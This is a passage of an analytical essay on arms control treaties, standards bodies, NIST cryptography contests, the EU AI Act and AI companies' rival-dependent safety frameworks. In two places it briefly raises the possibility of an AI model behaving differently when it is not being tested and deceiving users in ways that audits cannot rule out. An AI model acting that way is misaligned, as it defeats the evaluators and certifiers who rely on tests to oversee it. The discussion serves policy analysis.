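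All but one of the witnesses at the Senate hearings thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, according to the Senate debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The argument was over whether it would stay ahead. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, opposed the treaty. *Time* reported Senator John Stennis's account of the general's secret testimony, in which Power doubted that the country "can or would" keep its superiority. "Can" raises a technical question about what scientists could learn from underground tests, while "would" raises the question of whether the treaty would lull the country into complacency.

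The Joint Chiefs accepted that the treaty had military disadvantages but did not think them serious enough to oppose it. Taylor said that their gravest reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance". They therefore asked for four safeguards:

- a vigorous and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
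- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
- better means of detecting violations

Kennedy accepted the safeguards, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Krepon attributes more than 700 underground tests to the safeguards, which is nearly every test the United States carried out between the treaty and the end of its testing in September 1992. But the United States had resumed underground testing before the treaty, in September 1961, and carried out nearly 100 tests above and below ground in 1962. Soviet leaders had no Senate to win over, yet Scoville (1977) observes that both superpowers moved their tests underground and then tested at a higher rate than before.

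How many of the 700 tests would have happened anyway depends on the alternative. Without any treaty, there would probably have been a similar number of tests, some of them in the open air. With a treaty but no safeguards, there might have been fewer. Seven hundred tests in 29 years is about 24 a year. If the laboratories would have carried out 20 a year without the safeguards, the safeguards added about 120 tests; at 10 a year, they added about 410.

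The smaller addition seems more likely for the 1960s, when the armed services wanted warheads for a new generation of missiles. The safeguards may have mattered more later on. A president who wanted to ban all tests would have had to break a promise of vigorous testing, and the laboratories and the military could hold him to it. Scoville, who thought the treaty had done nothing for arms control, says Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win wide support.

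The test ban may have made the public complacent, though the Joint Chiefs had worried about others becoming so. Fallout had frightened people, and it largely disappeared once the tests moved underground. The Los Angeles Times review suggests that putting testing out of sight made it more acceptable. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion", because it had seemed to promise control of nuclear weapons but had not delivered it. A ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996. The treaty had removed most of the fallout that worried voters, which probably made it harder to keep them interested in further arms control.

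### Kissinger's reply

The fear of euphoria returned in 1972, when the Nixon administration asked Congress to support SALT I. At a White House briefing, Henry Kissinger said that the deepest question was "whether we can trust ourselves", rather than whether Americans could trust the Soviets. Some critics had no objection to the terms and feared only the relaxation that might follow. Kissinger answered that nobody should have to keep up tension to carry out programmes that national survival required anyway. He did not want a country that could act only on what it opposed.

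Kissinger's argument is hard to fault in principle. A government that prolongs a dangerous quarrel to protect its defence budget is risking war to fund preparations against it. But Kissinger was promoting agreements he had helped to negotiate. He was also saying how a sensible country ought to behave, whereas the critics were predicting how the United States would behave.

Events before the agreement give his view some support. Congress nearly refused to fund Nixon's missile defences in 1969, when no treaty could explain its reluctance, so tension with Moscow had not guaranteed funding.

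The administration didn't rely on the country's good sense, however. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the SALT agreements depended on funding for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Like the Joint Chiefs in 1963, he used the agreements to get commitments that might have been harder to win without them. The budgets that followed show little sign of complacency, but budgets alone can't establish whether the fear of it was groundless or Laird had prevented it.

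### The Biological Weapons Convention

The history of biological weapons is much harder for supporters of cooperation to explain. In November 1969 Nixon renounced them for the United States, which destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable on the battlefield and that nuclear weapons deterred attacks well enough. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, extended the ban to every state that joined. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but allows research for defence.

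The convention provided no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

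Critics of arms control can fairly say that the United States kept its word while the Soviet Union used the Biological Weapons Convention as cover, but this doesn't show that the treaty made the United States complacent. Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed the convention, because he thought they were of little use. The United States also didn't assume that the Soviet Union was complying. It raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980 and formally accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984. Officials suspected violations for years but couldn't prove their extent.

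Inspection would not have been an easy remedy. In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, Krass (1996) points out that nearly every country uses the relevant materials and equipment to process food or make medicines. He concludes that monitoring possible weapons sites worldwide would be extremely expensive, highly intrusive and still imperfect.

Comparing cases in which only one was present helps separate the effects of complacency from those of a lack of inspection. By 1992 the American and British governments were alarmed, and they reached an agreement with Russia to make the three countries' biological programmes more open. Foreign teams visited some civilian sites, but Russia kept its main military ones closed, and without access to them, vigilance was not enough to resolve the doubts. The United States had been party to the ABM Treaty for eleven years when its satellites found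 the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the treaty. Any relaxation the treaty had caused did not prevent detection, because a huge radar is easy to see from space.

These two cases suggest that the lack of access did more harm than complacency, although a radar and a fermenter differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The two causes were also connected. Western governments had accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that cheating would therefore not matter much. That was a kind of complacency, but it came before the treaty and shaped it.

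Soviet officials may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections in the United States might have weakened that excuse for the programme, though they would hardly have removed the attraction of being the only superpower with biological weapons.

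### Myths and false alarms

The most thorough recent statement of the sceptical case comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States obeys treaties to the letter and sometimes beyond it, while authoritarian rivals ignore them when they become inconvenient. She traces this to five mistaken beliefs:

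1. Freer trade will bring peace.
2. The arms control process improves political relations by itself.
3. Rivals arm because the United States does, and will stop if it stops.
4. Adversaries think as Washington does.
5. Other states will comply, or can be made to.

Her evidence for relaxation comes mainly from the years after the Cold War. The United States delayed, reduced or cancelled new nuclear weapons, stopped testing, and lost much of its skill in developing and producing warheads. She says Russia and China kept their skills. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, a paper from the same institute, Trachtenberg (2021) similarly complains that the United States cut its arsenal under treaties and then often failed to modernise what remained.

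The United States did relax, but the timing makes it hard to blame treaties. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and most countries spend less on weapons when their main enemy disappears. The last American nuclear test was in September 1992, four years before President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although Dodge says testing stopped after he signed. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. She also wrongly says the ABM Treaty prohibited research on missile defence, when it allowed research and a limited deployment.

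Dodge has a stronger case on unequal compliance. The United States has observed the test ban for decades without ratifying it, while the Soviet biological programme was a severe violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. But a state that keeps to a bad agreement isn't necessarily complacent. It may fully understand the disadvantage and still comply because it values its reputation or hopes to keep other states in the agreement.

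Krepon replies that the alarms were usually false. NATO survived for decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, and the test ban did not leave the United States disarmed. By 2014, he wrote, critics had moved from opposing treaties to preventing new ones by blocking better monitoring, withholding money for existing agreements and delaying the appointment of negotiators.

Krepon is right about the more dramatic predictions. But if the Joint Chiefs demanded safeguards because they feared euphoria, and the safeguards then kept the laboratories busy, the absence of euphoria doesn't prove that the fear was unfounded, because the safeguards may have prevented it. Krepon cannot easily credit the safeguards with 700 tests and also treat the worry behind them as groundless. His list of false alarms also leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention.

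Dodge and Krepon both write as advocates. Dodge doubts that the United States needs new treaties and wants more warhead production. The Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations paid for her study. In its foreword, Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, accuses a "well-funded American arms control industry" of clinging to myths. Krepon spent much of his career promoting arms control, and his post was partly a complaint about the people obstructing it. Each chose examples that suited the argument, so the examples are better evidence that lulling and false alarms can occur than of how often they do.

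Podhoretz's naval example probably deserves more attention than either gives it. The United States built fewer warships than the treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of the full permitted size until 1934. This is consistent with a lulling effect, but the Depression and a public tired of foreign wars would have produced the same result without any treaty.

### Safeguards and their price

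Some of Dodge's proposals require no new weapons and would help even a government that wanted more treaties. She suggests giving every American negotiating team a "red team", a separate group that looks for wishful thinking. Congress would ask in advance which violations were most likely and what the United States would do about each. Presidents would make less of signing ceremonies, so that they had less to lose by admitting later that the other side was cheating.

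The 1963 safeguards went further and paid for laboratories and detectors to keep running. Such funding is probably the best protection against complacency, because it gives scientists a reason to stay and a government a way to notice cheating even if people stop being afraid.

It can also keep the rivalry going. Jacobson and Stein describe two conflicting aims in American policy from 1945 onwards, to develop nuclear weapons and to control them. The safeguards served both aims. They made the treaty acceptable to the Joint Chiefs by promising continued work on the weapons that its supporters hoped to restrain. That work gave Soviet planners good reason to respond.

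The test ban negotiations of the 1990s led to a similar but more expensive bargain. Krass reports that the US Department of Energy planned to spend $3.6 billion to $4 billion a year on keeping its warheads reliable without tests, at least 50 times the cost of monitoring the ban, although much of the work would have been necessary anyway. The programme would keep a group of weapons scientists employed and preserve the ability to resume testing. One laser laboratory, the National Ignition Facility, would cost more than the country saved by giving up about five tests a year. Many states without nuclear weapons saw such programmes as testing by other means. Krass warns that this could weaken the ban's main benefit, which was to persuade those states that the nuclear powers took disarmament seriously.

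The kind of work a safeguard funds therefore matters. Better detectors help a state catch cheating and do little to threaten a rival that complies. A week after the 1963 treaty took effect, the United States launched its first Vela satellites, which monitored space, and later the atmosphere, for nuclear explosions. Continued weapons testing also preserves skill, but the rival sees new warheads. The choice is less clear for biological weapons, because a laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon. A large budget for biological defence could therefore convince the other side that the treaty was a sham.

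Comparing total military spending before and after a treaty cannot show whether the treaty lulled states into spending less or stimulated them to spend more, because the threat also changes and the two effects may cancel out. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical thesis on treaties between 1816 and 1987, compares treaties that limit weapons with treaties that set humanitarian rules for war, and finds different patterns of military spending around the two. The comparison is useful because humanitarian rules, such as those on the treatment of prisoners, give states little reason to worry less about a rival's weapons. It is only rough, though, because states may sign the two kinds of treaty in quite different circumstances.

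A better test would compare a government's spending plans from just before negotiations began with what it spent afterwards, separately for weapons the treaty limited, weapons it did not, and monitoring. The Pentagon has prepared multi-year spending plans since the early 1960s, so this would be possible for most of the American treaties. If the treaty had a lulling effect, legislators would have cited it when dropping programmes that officials still wanted. Stimulation would appear as unplanned programmes that were added because a general or senator made them a condition of support. Researchers would also need to examine treaties that passed without safeguards, to see whether effort fell in their absence.

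## Standards bodies, where rivals agree on rules and compete on products

Companies that compete for the same customers routinely make technical agreements, while states rarely agree to limit their weapons. A typical laptop uses 250 to 500 standards to work with other products, according to an estimate that Farrell and Simcoe cite. Engineers from rival firms write many of these standards together in standards bodies. The firms agree on the parts that have to match and compete over the rest.

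Other standards set minimum levels of safety or specify how to measure a product's performance. About 43 per cent of American national standards concern compatibility, and much of the rest concerns safety and measurement. AI needs both kinds, but rivals have much stronger reasons to follow compatibility standards than safety standards.

### From proposal to published standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Simcoe describes its procedure:

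1. Participants identify a problem and ask to form a working group. A steering group of about 20 people, mostly long-standing members, must approve it, which prevents two groups from doing the same work.
2. Anyone can post a proposal. The working group debates it by email and at three meetings a year, and a proposal that its authors leave unrevised for six months expires.
3. The chair of the working group decides whether it has reached "rough consensus". The IETF doesn't define this formally, but it means support from well over half of the active participants.
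4. The chair invites final objections from the group. The steering group then reviews the proposal, invites objections from the whole IETF, and may send the proposal back.
5. The IETF publishes the standard, and companies decide whether to use it.

Other bodies have stricter consensus rules. Most accredited American bodies require a large majority and a formal reply to every objection made in good faith. A determined minority can therefore delay a standard for a long time, though it can't block one permanently. Objections can also save effort. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) studies both abandoned and successful IETF projects and finds that comments from other members help developers learn sooner whether a project is worth continuing.

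The IETF has no power to make anyone adopt its standards, and rarely needs it, because a manufacturer that ignored them would sell equipment that could not communicate with everyone else's. Consensus helps because it gives each company reason to think many others will adopt the standard too. Smaller groups can give the same assurance through their membership. For example, the original sponsors of the USB connector included Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft.

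### What members still compete over

Members may all want a common standard and still disagree about whose technology it should use. The member whose technology is chosen may collect patent fees, bring out the first products and avoid redesigning what it already sells. Rysman and Simcoe report in *Patents and SSO Performance* that IBM spent an estimated $500 million on standards work in 2005, which suggests how much these advantages can be worth.

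Members also compete over what the standard should cover. A company usually wants common rules for the parts that work alongside its product, and freedom to differ in the part it makes best. Farrell and Simcoe mention a networking start-up, Ember, that allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology.

Patents are a particular problem because, once manufacturers have designed products around a standard, a patent holder could charge them for the cost of switching to something else as well as for the value of the invention. Many standards bodies therefore require members to disclose relevant patents and license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. A promise to be reasonable is hard to enforce, and it does not bind patent holders outside the body.

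Licence terms vary widely between standards. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, reports that companies using the Bluetooth wireless standard had to license their relevant patents to each other without charge. The consortium behind HDMI, a standard for connecting screens, charged manufacturers 15 cents a device, or 5 cents if they used the HDMI logo.

A company that expects to lose in one standards body can take its technology to another. It will look for a body that is friendly to its design but still respected enough to persuade customers. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found that the bodies most sympathetic to the owners of technology asked them for fewer concessions. An AI developer choosing among safety standards could shop around in the same way, and buyers might not know which certificate was easiest to get.

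Once a standard is published, companies compete on price, speed and design. A common standard can make this competition fiercer, because customers can change supplier without replacing everything else.

### How commerce slowed the internet's standards

Simcoe's study of the IETF from 1993 to 2003 measured how much these private interests slow a standards body down. Most early IETF members were academics or government researchers, and the US National Science Foundation's rules barred commercial use of the internet before 1991. People from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. They brought commercial rivalries into the IETF's work, as when Microsoft and AOL sent competing proposals to the instant messaging working group while they were fighting over that market.

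Standards took longer as companies arrived, but the technology was also becoming more complicated and the reviewers busier. To separate these causes, Simcoe used the informational and experimental documents that the IETF publishes alongside its standards. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them because the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to comply. If complexity or busy reviewers caused the delay, these documents should have slowed down as much as the standards did.

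Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of private-sector email addresses on a working group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". Among the 2,601 proposals in his main sample, those that became standards took an average of 774 days and those that became unendorsed documents took 595. The gap was wider in the more commercial groups. He estimated the effect of one extra percentage point of private-sector participation in several ways:

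| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standards compared with unendorsed documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Corrected for proposals that changed category | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison | 4.2 | 126 |

Private-sector participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, so the main estimate implies a delay of about eight months. These figures come from Simcoe's June 2010 draft. The abstract of the published 2012 article also attributes the slowdown to conflicts caused by commercialisation, but gives no figures in days.

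Only part of the eight months is a slowdown in standards. In the main comparison, each extra percentage point went with about 4.5 more days for a standard and 3.3 fewer for an unendorsed document. Over 30 points, standards therefore took about four and a half months longer. The rest is time they would have saved if they had sped up as the other documents did. That assumption is reasonable if the two kinds of document differ only in how much companies fight over them, but nobody can check it directly.

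A proposal that meets fierce opposition can also end up as an unendorsed document, so its long delay is counted in that group instead. Simcoe tried to correct for this by checking each first draft for words such as "must" and "shall", which have a formal meaning in IETF standards and suggest that the authors wanted endorsement. The correction raised the estimate to 12.3 days, but with a wide margin of error.

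Other patterns support his explanation. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing most, and almost absent in some of the older and more settled parts of the network. The gap in waiting time between standards and other documents was also about five months longer for academic and non-profit authors than for company authors. Simcoe suggests the academic and non-profit authors had less to trade, since they could not offer rivals cheap patent licences or support on another committee.

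The IETF slowed down because more of its members cared about the result and so argued for longer. This supports the complaint that people who must act together move slowly, but not the claim that cooperation makes people complacent.

### When delay is worth having

Some delay is useful, because engineers can improve a design while they argue about it. In Simcoe's model of a standards committee, delay is wasteful only if members favour particular designs and find it costly to compensate each other. A small example, not his, shows why both conditions are necessary.

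Suppose two firms, A and B, each propose a design for a standard, and A's is better. Adopting it now is worth 10 points to A and 6 to B, which would have to redesign its product. If they wait another round, each firm is equally likely to have the better design, but each loses 1 point to the delay. B expects (10 + 6)/2 − 1 = 7 points from waiting, so it rejects A's design. The delay is wasteful because the firms would get 14 points between them instead of 16.

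If A can pay B 1 point in cash, B has no reason to hold out, so they agree at once and A keeps 9 points. But if A can compensate B only by altering the design, and each point B gains takes 4 points from A, A would be left with 6 points. That is less than the 7 it expects from waiting, so the argument continues. If neither firm had a favourite, adoption would be worth 8 points to each, and they would settle immediately unless another round of work was likely to improve the design by more than they would lose from the delay.

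Standards bodies usually restrict payments between members, partly because they fear antitrust lawsuits, so members have to compensate each other with technical compromises or promises of cheap licences. A committee of AI developers writing safety rules would probably meet both of Simcoe's conditions for wasteful delay. Each developer would prefer the tests it already runs, and if one paid another for its support, regulators might suspect a cartel.

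### Ways to shorten the argument

Farrell and Simcoe describe several ways standards bodies limit delay. One is to publish a partial standard that covers only what members agree on and leaves the rest to each company. Engineers can often bridge the remaining differences with converters. But a converter can't make up for a missing safety requirement, and the requirement members find hardest to agree on may be the most important.

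A standards body can also put competing camps in separate groups. This works well if customers want variety and can easily connect the resulting products, but it can harden the conflict. The backers of Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two incompatible video discs, each set up a forum to promote their format and then competed for the market.

Starting early avoids some of the conflict that Simcoe found, because companies have not yet built products to protect. But they contribute little technology when they don't expect to profit from it, so universities and government laboratories have to do much of the work. Early standards for AI safety would also be hard to write because they would need tests for systems that nobody had built.

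Finally, an outside party, such as a large customer, a dominant company or a government, can decide for everyone. It can act quickly, but it may know too little to choose well, and a government may be swayed by the industry it regulates. In Farrell and Simcoe's analysis, the outside party often does better if it lets a committee examine the options before choosing. A member's threat to go ahead alone, as in Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, can also end a deadlock.

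### Contests to choose an encryption standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run cryptography contests in which experts scrutinise the entries and NIST, rather than the competitors, chooses the winner. In the late 1990s it needed to replace an ageing method of encrypting sensitive but unclassified government information, so it invited designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and received 15 from around the world. Cryptographers tried to break them over two rounds, and in October 2000 NIST chose the design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as Jackson (2000) reported in *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*.

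The entrants had good reason to look for flaws in each other's work. At the first conference, cryptographers, several with entries of their own, broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, soon after its designers presented it. NIST had also required entrants to let everyone use the winning design royalty-free. The winners therefore gained prestige but no licence income, and the losers could adopt the design without paying a rival.

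Jackson called the process a competition. Smid and Foti (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, call it "a cooperative multiyear effort" by government, industry and academics. Both descriptions are accurate, because the process was a bounded competition. Participants competed by trying to break each other's entries, and this rivalry was useful because they also cooperated by publishing their designs and accepting a common judge.

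It also meant that the US government needed far less trust in the two Belgian winners than if their design had been secret. The government could adopt a foreign design because everyone had seen how it worked and many experts had tried to break it.

NIST later used the same approach to prepare for quantum computers, which could break several widely used kinds of cryptography if they become large and reliable enough. Public scrutiny removed some weak designs in time. Researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

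### The attack on HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for more designs for digital signatures, which show that a message or software update came from its claimed sender. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists the 14 designs that reached the second round. After another 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in May 2026 that nine had advanced to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). One of the nine was HAWK, whose international team included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

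HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the key much easier to find, but had not found one that worked against HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

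HAWK's designers had published a small version as a target for attackers. The new method cut the expected work of breaking it from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic released a program that should do this in under four hours on a large server. The program signs a message with the key it finds to show that the key works. The two versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack, although the estimate for the smaller one fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸.

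Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of its parameters would have restored its security but made it too cumbersome to compete with the other candidates. The alternatives therefore helped settle the matter quickly. If HAWK had been the only candidate, its designers would have had good reason to repair it, and NIST would have had good reason to wait for them. It also helped that nobody had yet built products around HAWK.

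The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the process was slower than the one-day withdrawal suggests. Two rounds of expert review had also missed the weakness. Still, the contest gave outsiders a published design and a reason to examine it before anyone depended on it.

Scrutiny has continued after adoption. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that in November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards already in use, though Anthropic said the attack posed no practical risk.

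These contests partly answer the worry about urgency. Everyone gained from a sound common standard, and each cryptographer still had personal reasons to find flaws first. A contest to make AI safer could use the same incentives if rivals could examine each other's safeguards and a neutral judge rewarded those who broke them.

It would also need results that others could check easily. Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, but they could not do the same with an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES from the same project. The model found the AES attack in a week, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A claim to have shown that an AI model would never deceive its users would be even harder to check, because one failed attempt to make it deceive them proves very little.

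### Why Europe's AI standards ran late

The European Union has asked standards bodies to settle much harder questions about AI. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The Act states these duties broadly and relies on standards for the details. If the EU has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. A company may use another method, but then has to show that the method is good enough.

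In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline for several reasons. Legislators did not finish the AI Act until 2024, so the engineers began work before they knew exactly what the law would require. Existing international standards mostly helped an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the Act was meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. The committee had to turn these aims into requirements that an auditor could check, and get experts from many countries to agree on them.

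Simcoe's explanation probably covers only part of this delay. Companies had commercial reasons to prefer requirements that matched what they already did. But the committee also faced questions that would have been difficult even without rivalry, such as how much bias an employer should tolerate in hiring software. Engineers can test whether two devices exchange data correctly, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as fair.

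Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other guidance were ready, with fixed dates when the duties would apply regardless. The resulting 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The missing standards were one practical reason for the delay, because without them companies would have had to guess what the law required. Another was that many companies and some governments had been asking for lighter rules to help Europe compete.

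If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, companies on the committee could have postponed their own obligations by prolonging the discussion. American carmakers of the 1960s had a similar incentive to say that pollution controls were not yet feasible. Such a rule is dangerous because it rewards delay, even if no one has stalled deliberately. A fixed date removes most of that incentive, although companies that have seen one deadline move may expect the next to move too.

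In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted some of the usual remedies for delay, letting small groups of experts finish the drafts furthest behind schedule and allowing a standard to be published without a final vote if it had already passed an earlier one. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. These shortcuts save time but give objectors fewer chances to be heard.

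### Common protocols for AI agents

Rival AI companies agreed much faster on how to connect their products. An AI agent often needs to search a company's files, use a calendar or run another program. Without a shared protocol, developers would have to build a separate connection between each model and each tool, so ten models and a hundred tools could require a thousand connections. A shared protocol reduces that to 110 implementations, because each model and each tool needs to support it only once.

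Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. Google also introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange tasks. It gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund within the same foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the fund.

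Anthropic moved first with MCP and its rivals followed, as in the market version of Farrell and Saloner's model, without a committee choosing the protocol from a list of candidates. The companies transferred it to a neutral organisation only later. Giving it away helped reassure companies that Anthropic would not change the terms once they depended on it. Xerox did much the same when its researchers used a standards body to give away Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in an office.

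Anthropic's rivals gave up little by agreeing to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Their agents could use more tools, and the companies could still compete on the quality of their models. MCP is therefore good evidence that fierce competitors can cooperate when each gains immediately, but it gives little reason to expect that they would accept a rule that delayed their next model.

The protocol's history also shows that connecting products and making them safe are separate tasks. The first version had no common procedure for a remote tool to check whether an agent had permission to use it, and the developers added one in March 2025. According to the specification, applications must get the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. An application has to format its messages correctly to connect, but it can connect without ever asking for consent.

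### Standards that do not enforce themselves

Economists sometimes call compatibility standards self-enforcing, because a company that departs from one loses customers without anyone having to punish it. Even a company that wanted another design usually does better by adopting the chosen one. But a company can often gain by departing from a safety standard. If nine companies carry out an expensive test, the tenth can save money by skipping it and sell a product that looks the same to the buyer.

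Suppose the test costs *k*, customers pay the company an extra *r* for passing it, and an inspector catches a company that skips it with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*. A company that cares only about profit will carry out the test if

*r* + *qF* > *k*.

For a compatibility standard, the reward from customers, *r*, is usually enough on its own to make firms comply, because customers soon notice a device that doesn't connect. For a test that makes a rare catastrophe less likely, *r* may be close to zero. If the test costs $10 million, customers reward it with $2 million and inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to be more than $40 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A standards body can write the test, but someone else normally has to inspect firms and fine offenders.

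This may help explain why different organisations write the two kinds of standard. Contreras (2016) observes in *A Tale of Two Layers* that government agencies develop some health, safety and environmental standards, while the private sector develops most standards for making products work together. Private bodies also write many safety standards, but these often depend on a law, an insurer or a large customer to require them.

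Certification can increase *r*. Simcoe notes that when companies gain less from matching each other's products, a certificate gives them another reason to comply, especially if consumers recognise the brand behind it. A certificate for AI safety would do less to reduce harm to outsiders, unless governments or insurers required it.

Rivals can sometimes enforce a safety standard without a regulator's inspections by making it a condition of connecting. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop accepting two old versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Website owners, who had been free to ignore the safer versions for years, now had to upgrade or lose visitors. Because the main browser makers acted together, a user who met a blocked site could not easily avoid the problem by switching browsers.

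AI companies could use agent protocols in the same way. A bank's systems might reject an agent that did not identify its operator or prove that a customer had authorised a payment. Computers can check these things in a fraction of a second, but they cannot check during a connection whether the developer tested the underlying model properly, or whether the model behaves differently when it is not being tested. The bank could ask for a certificate from an independent laboratory, but the certificate's reliability would depend on the quality of the laboratory's tests and how much access it had to the model.

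## How AI companies treat rivals and safety commitments

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that AI companies could cooperate on safety while competing for customers. Without cooperation, each company may test its systems less than the companies would all prefer, because it bears the cost of testing while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. They thought cooperation would be easier if, for example, companies expected their rivals to cooperate and would lose little if those rivals did not. These conditions are close to those Jervis had set out for states.

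### Clauses about reckless rivals

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each one calls for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

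When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

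In a February post, Google DeepMind (2025) called it "vital that all frontier AI developers work collectively" on security. In the framework it published that day, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has revised the framework twice since then, so the warning shows its position in early 2025. The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

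Anthropic's commitments are more detailed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that depend on what competitors do. The strictest of these apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

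| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
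| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the conditions in the first two. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. It could also go ahead by arguing that its model added little to the danger other companies had already created. If that argument played a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, would have to approve. Anthropic would also have to explain how its safeguards compared with its rivals' and what it had done to encourage regulation.

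### How the promises changed

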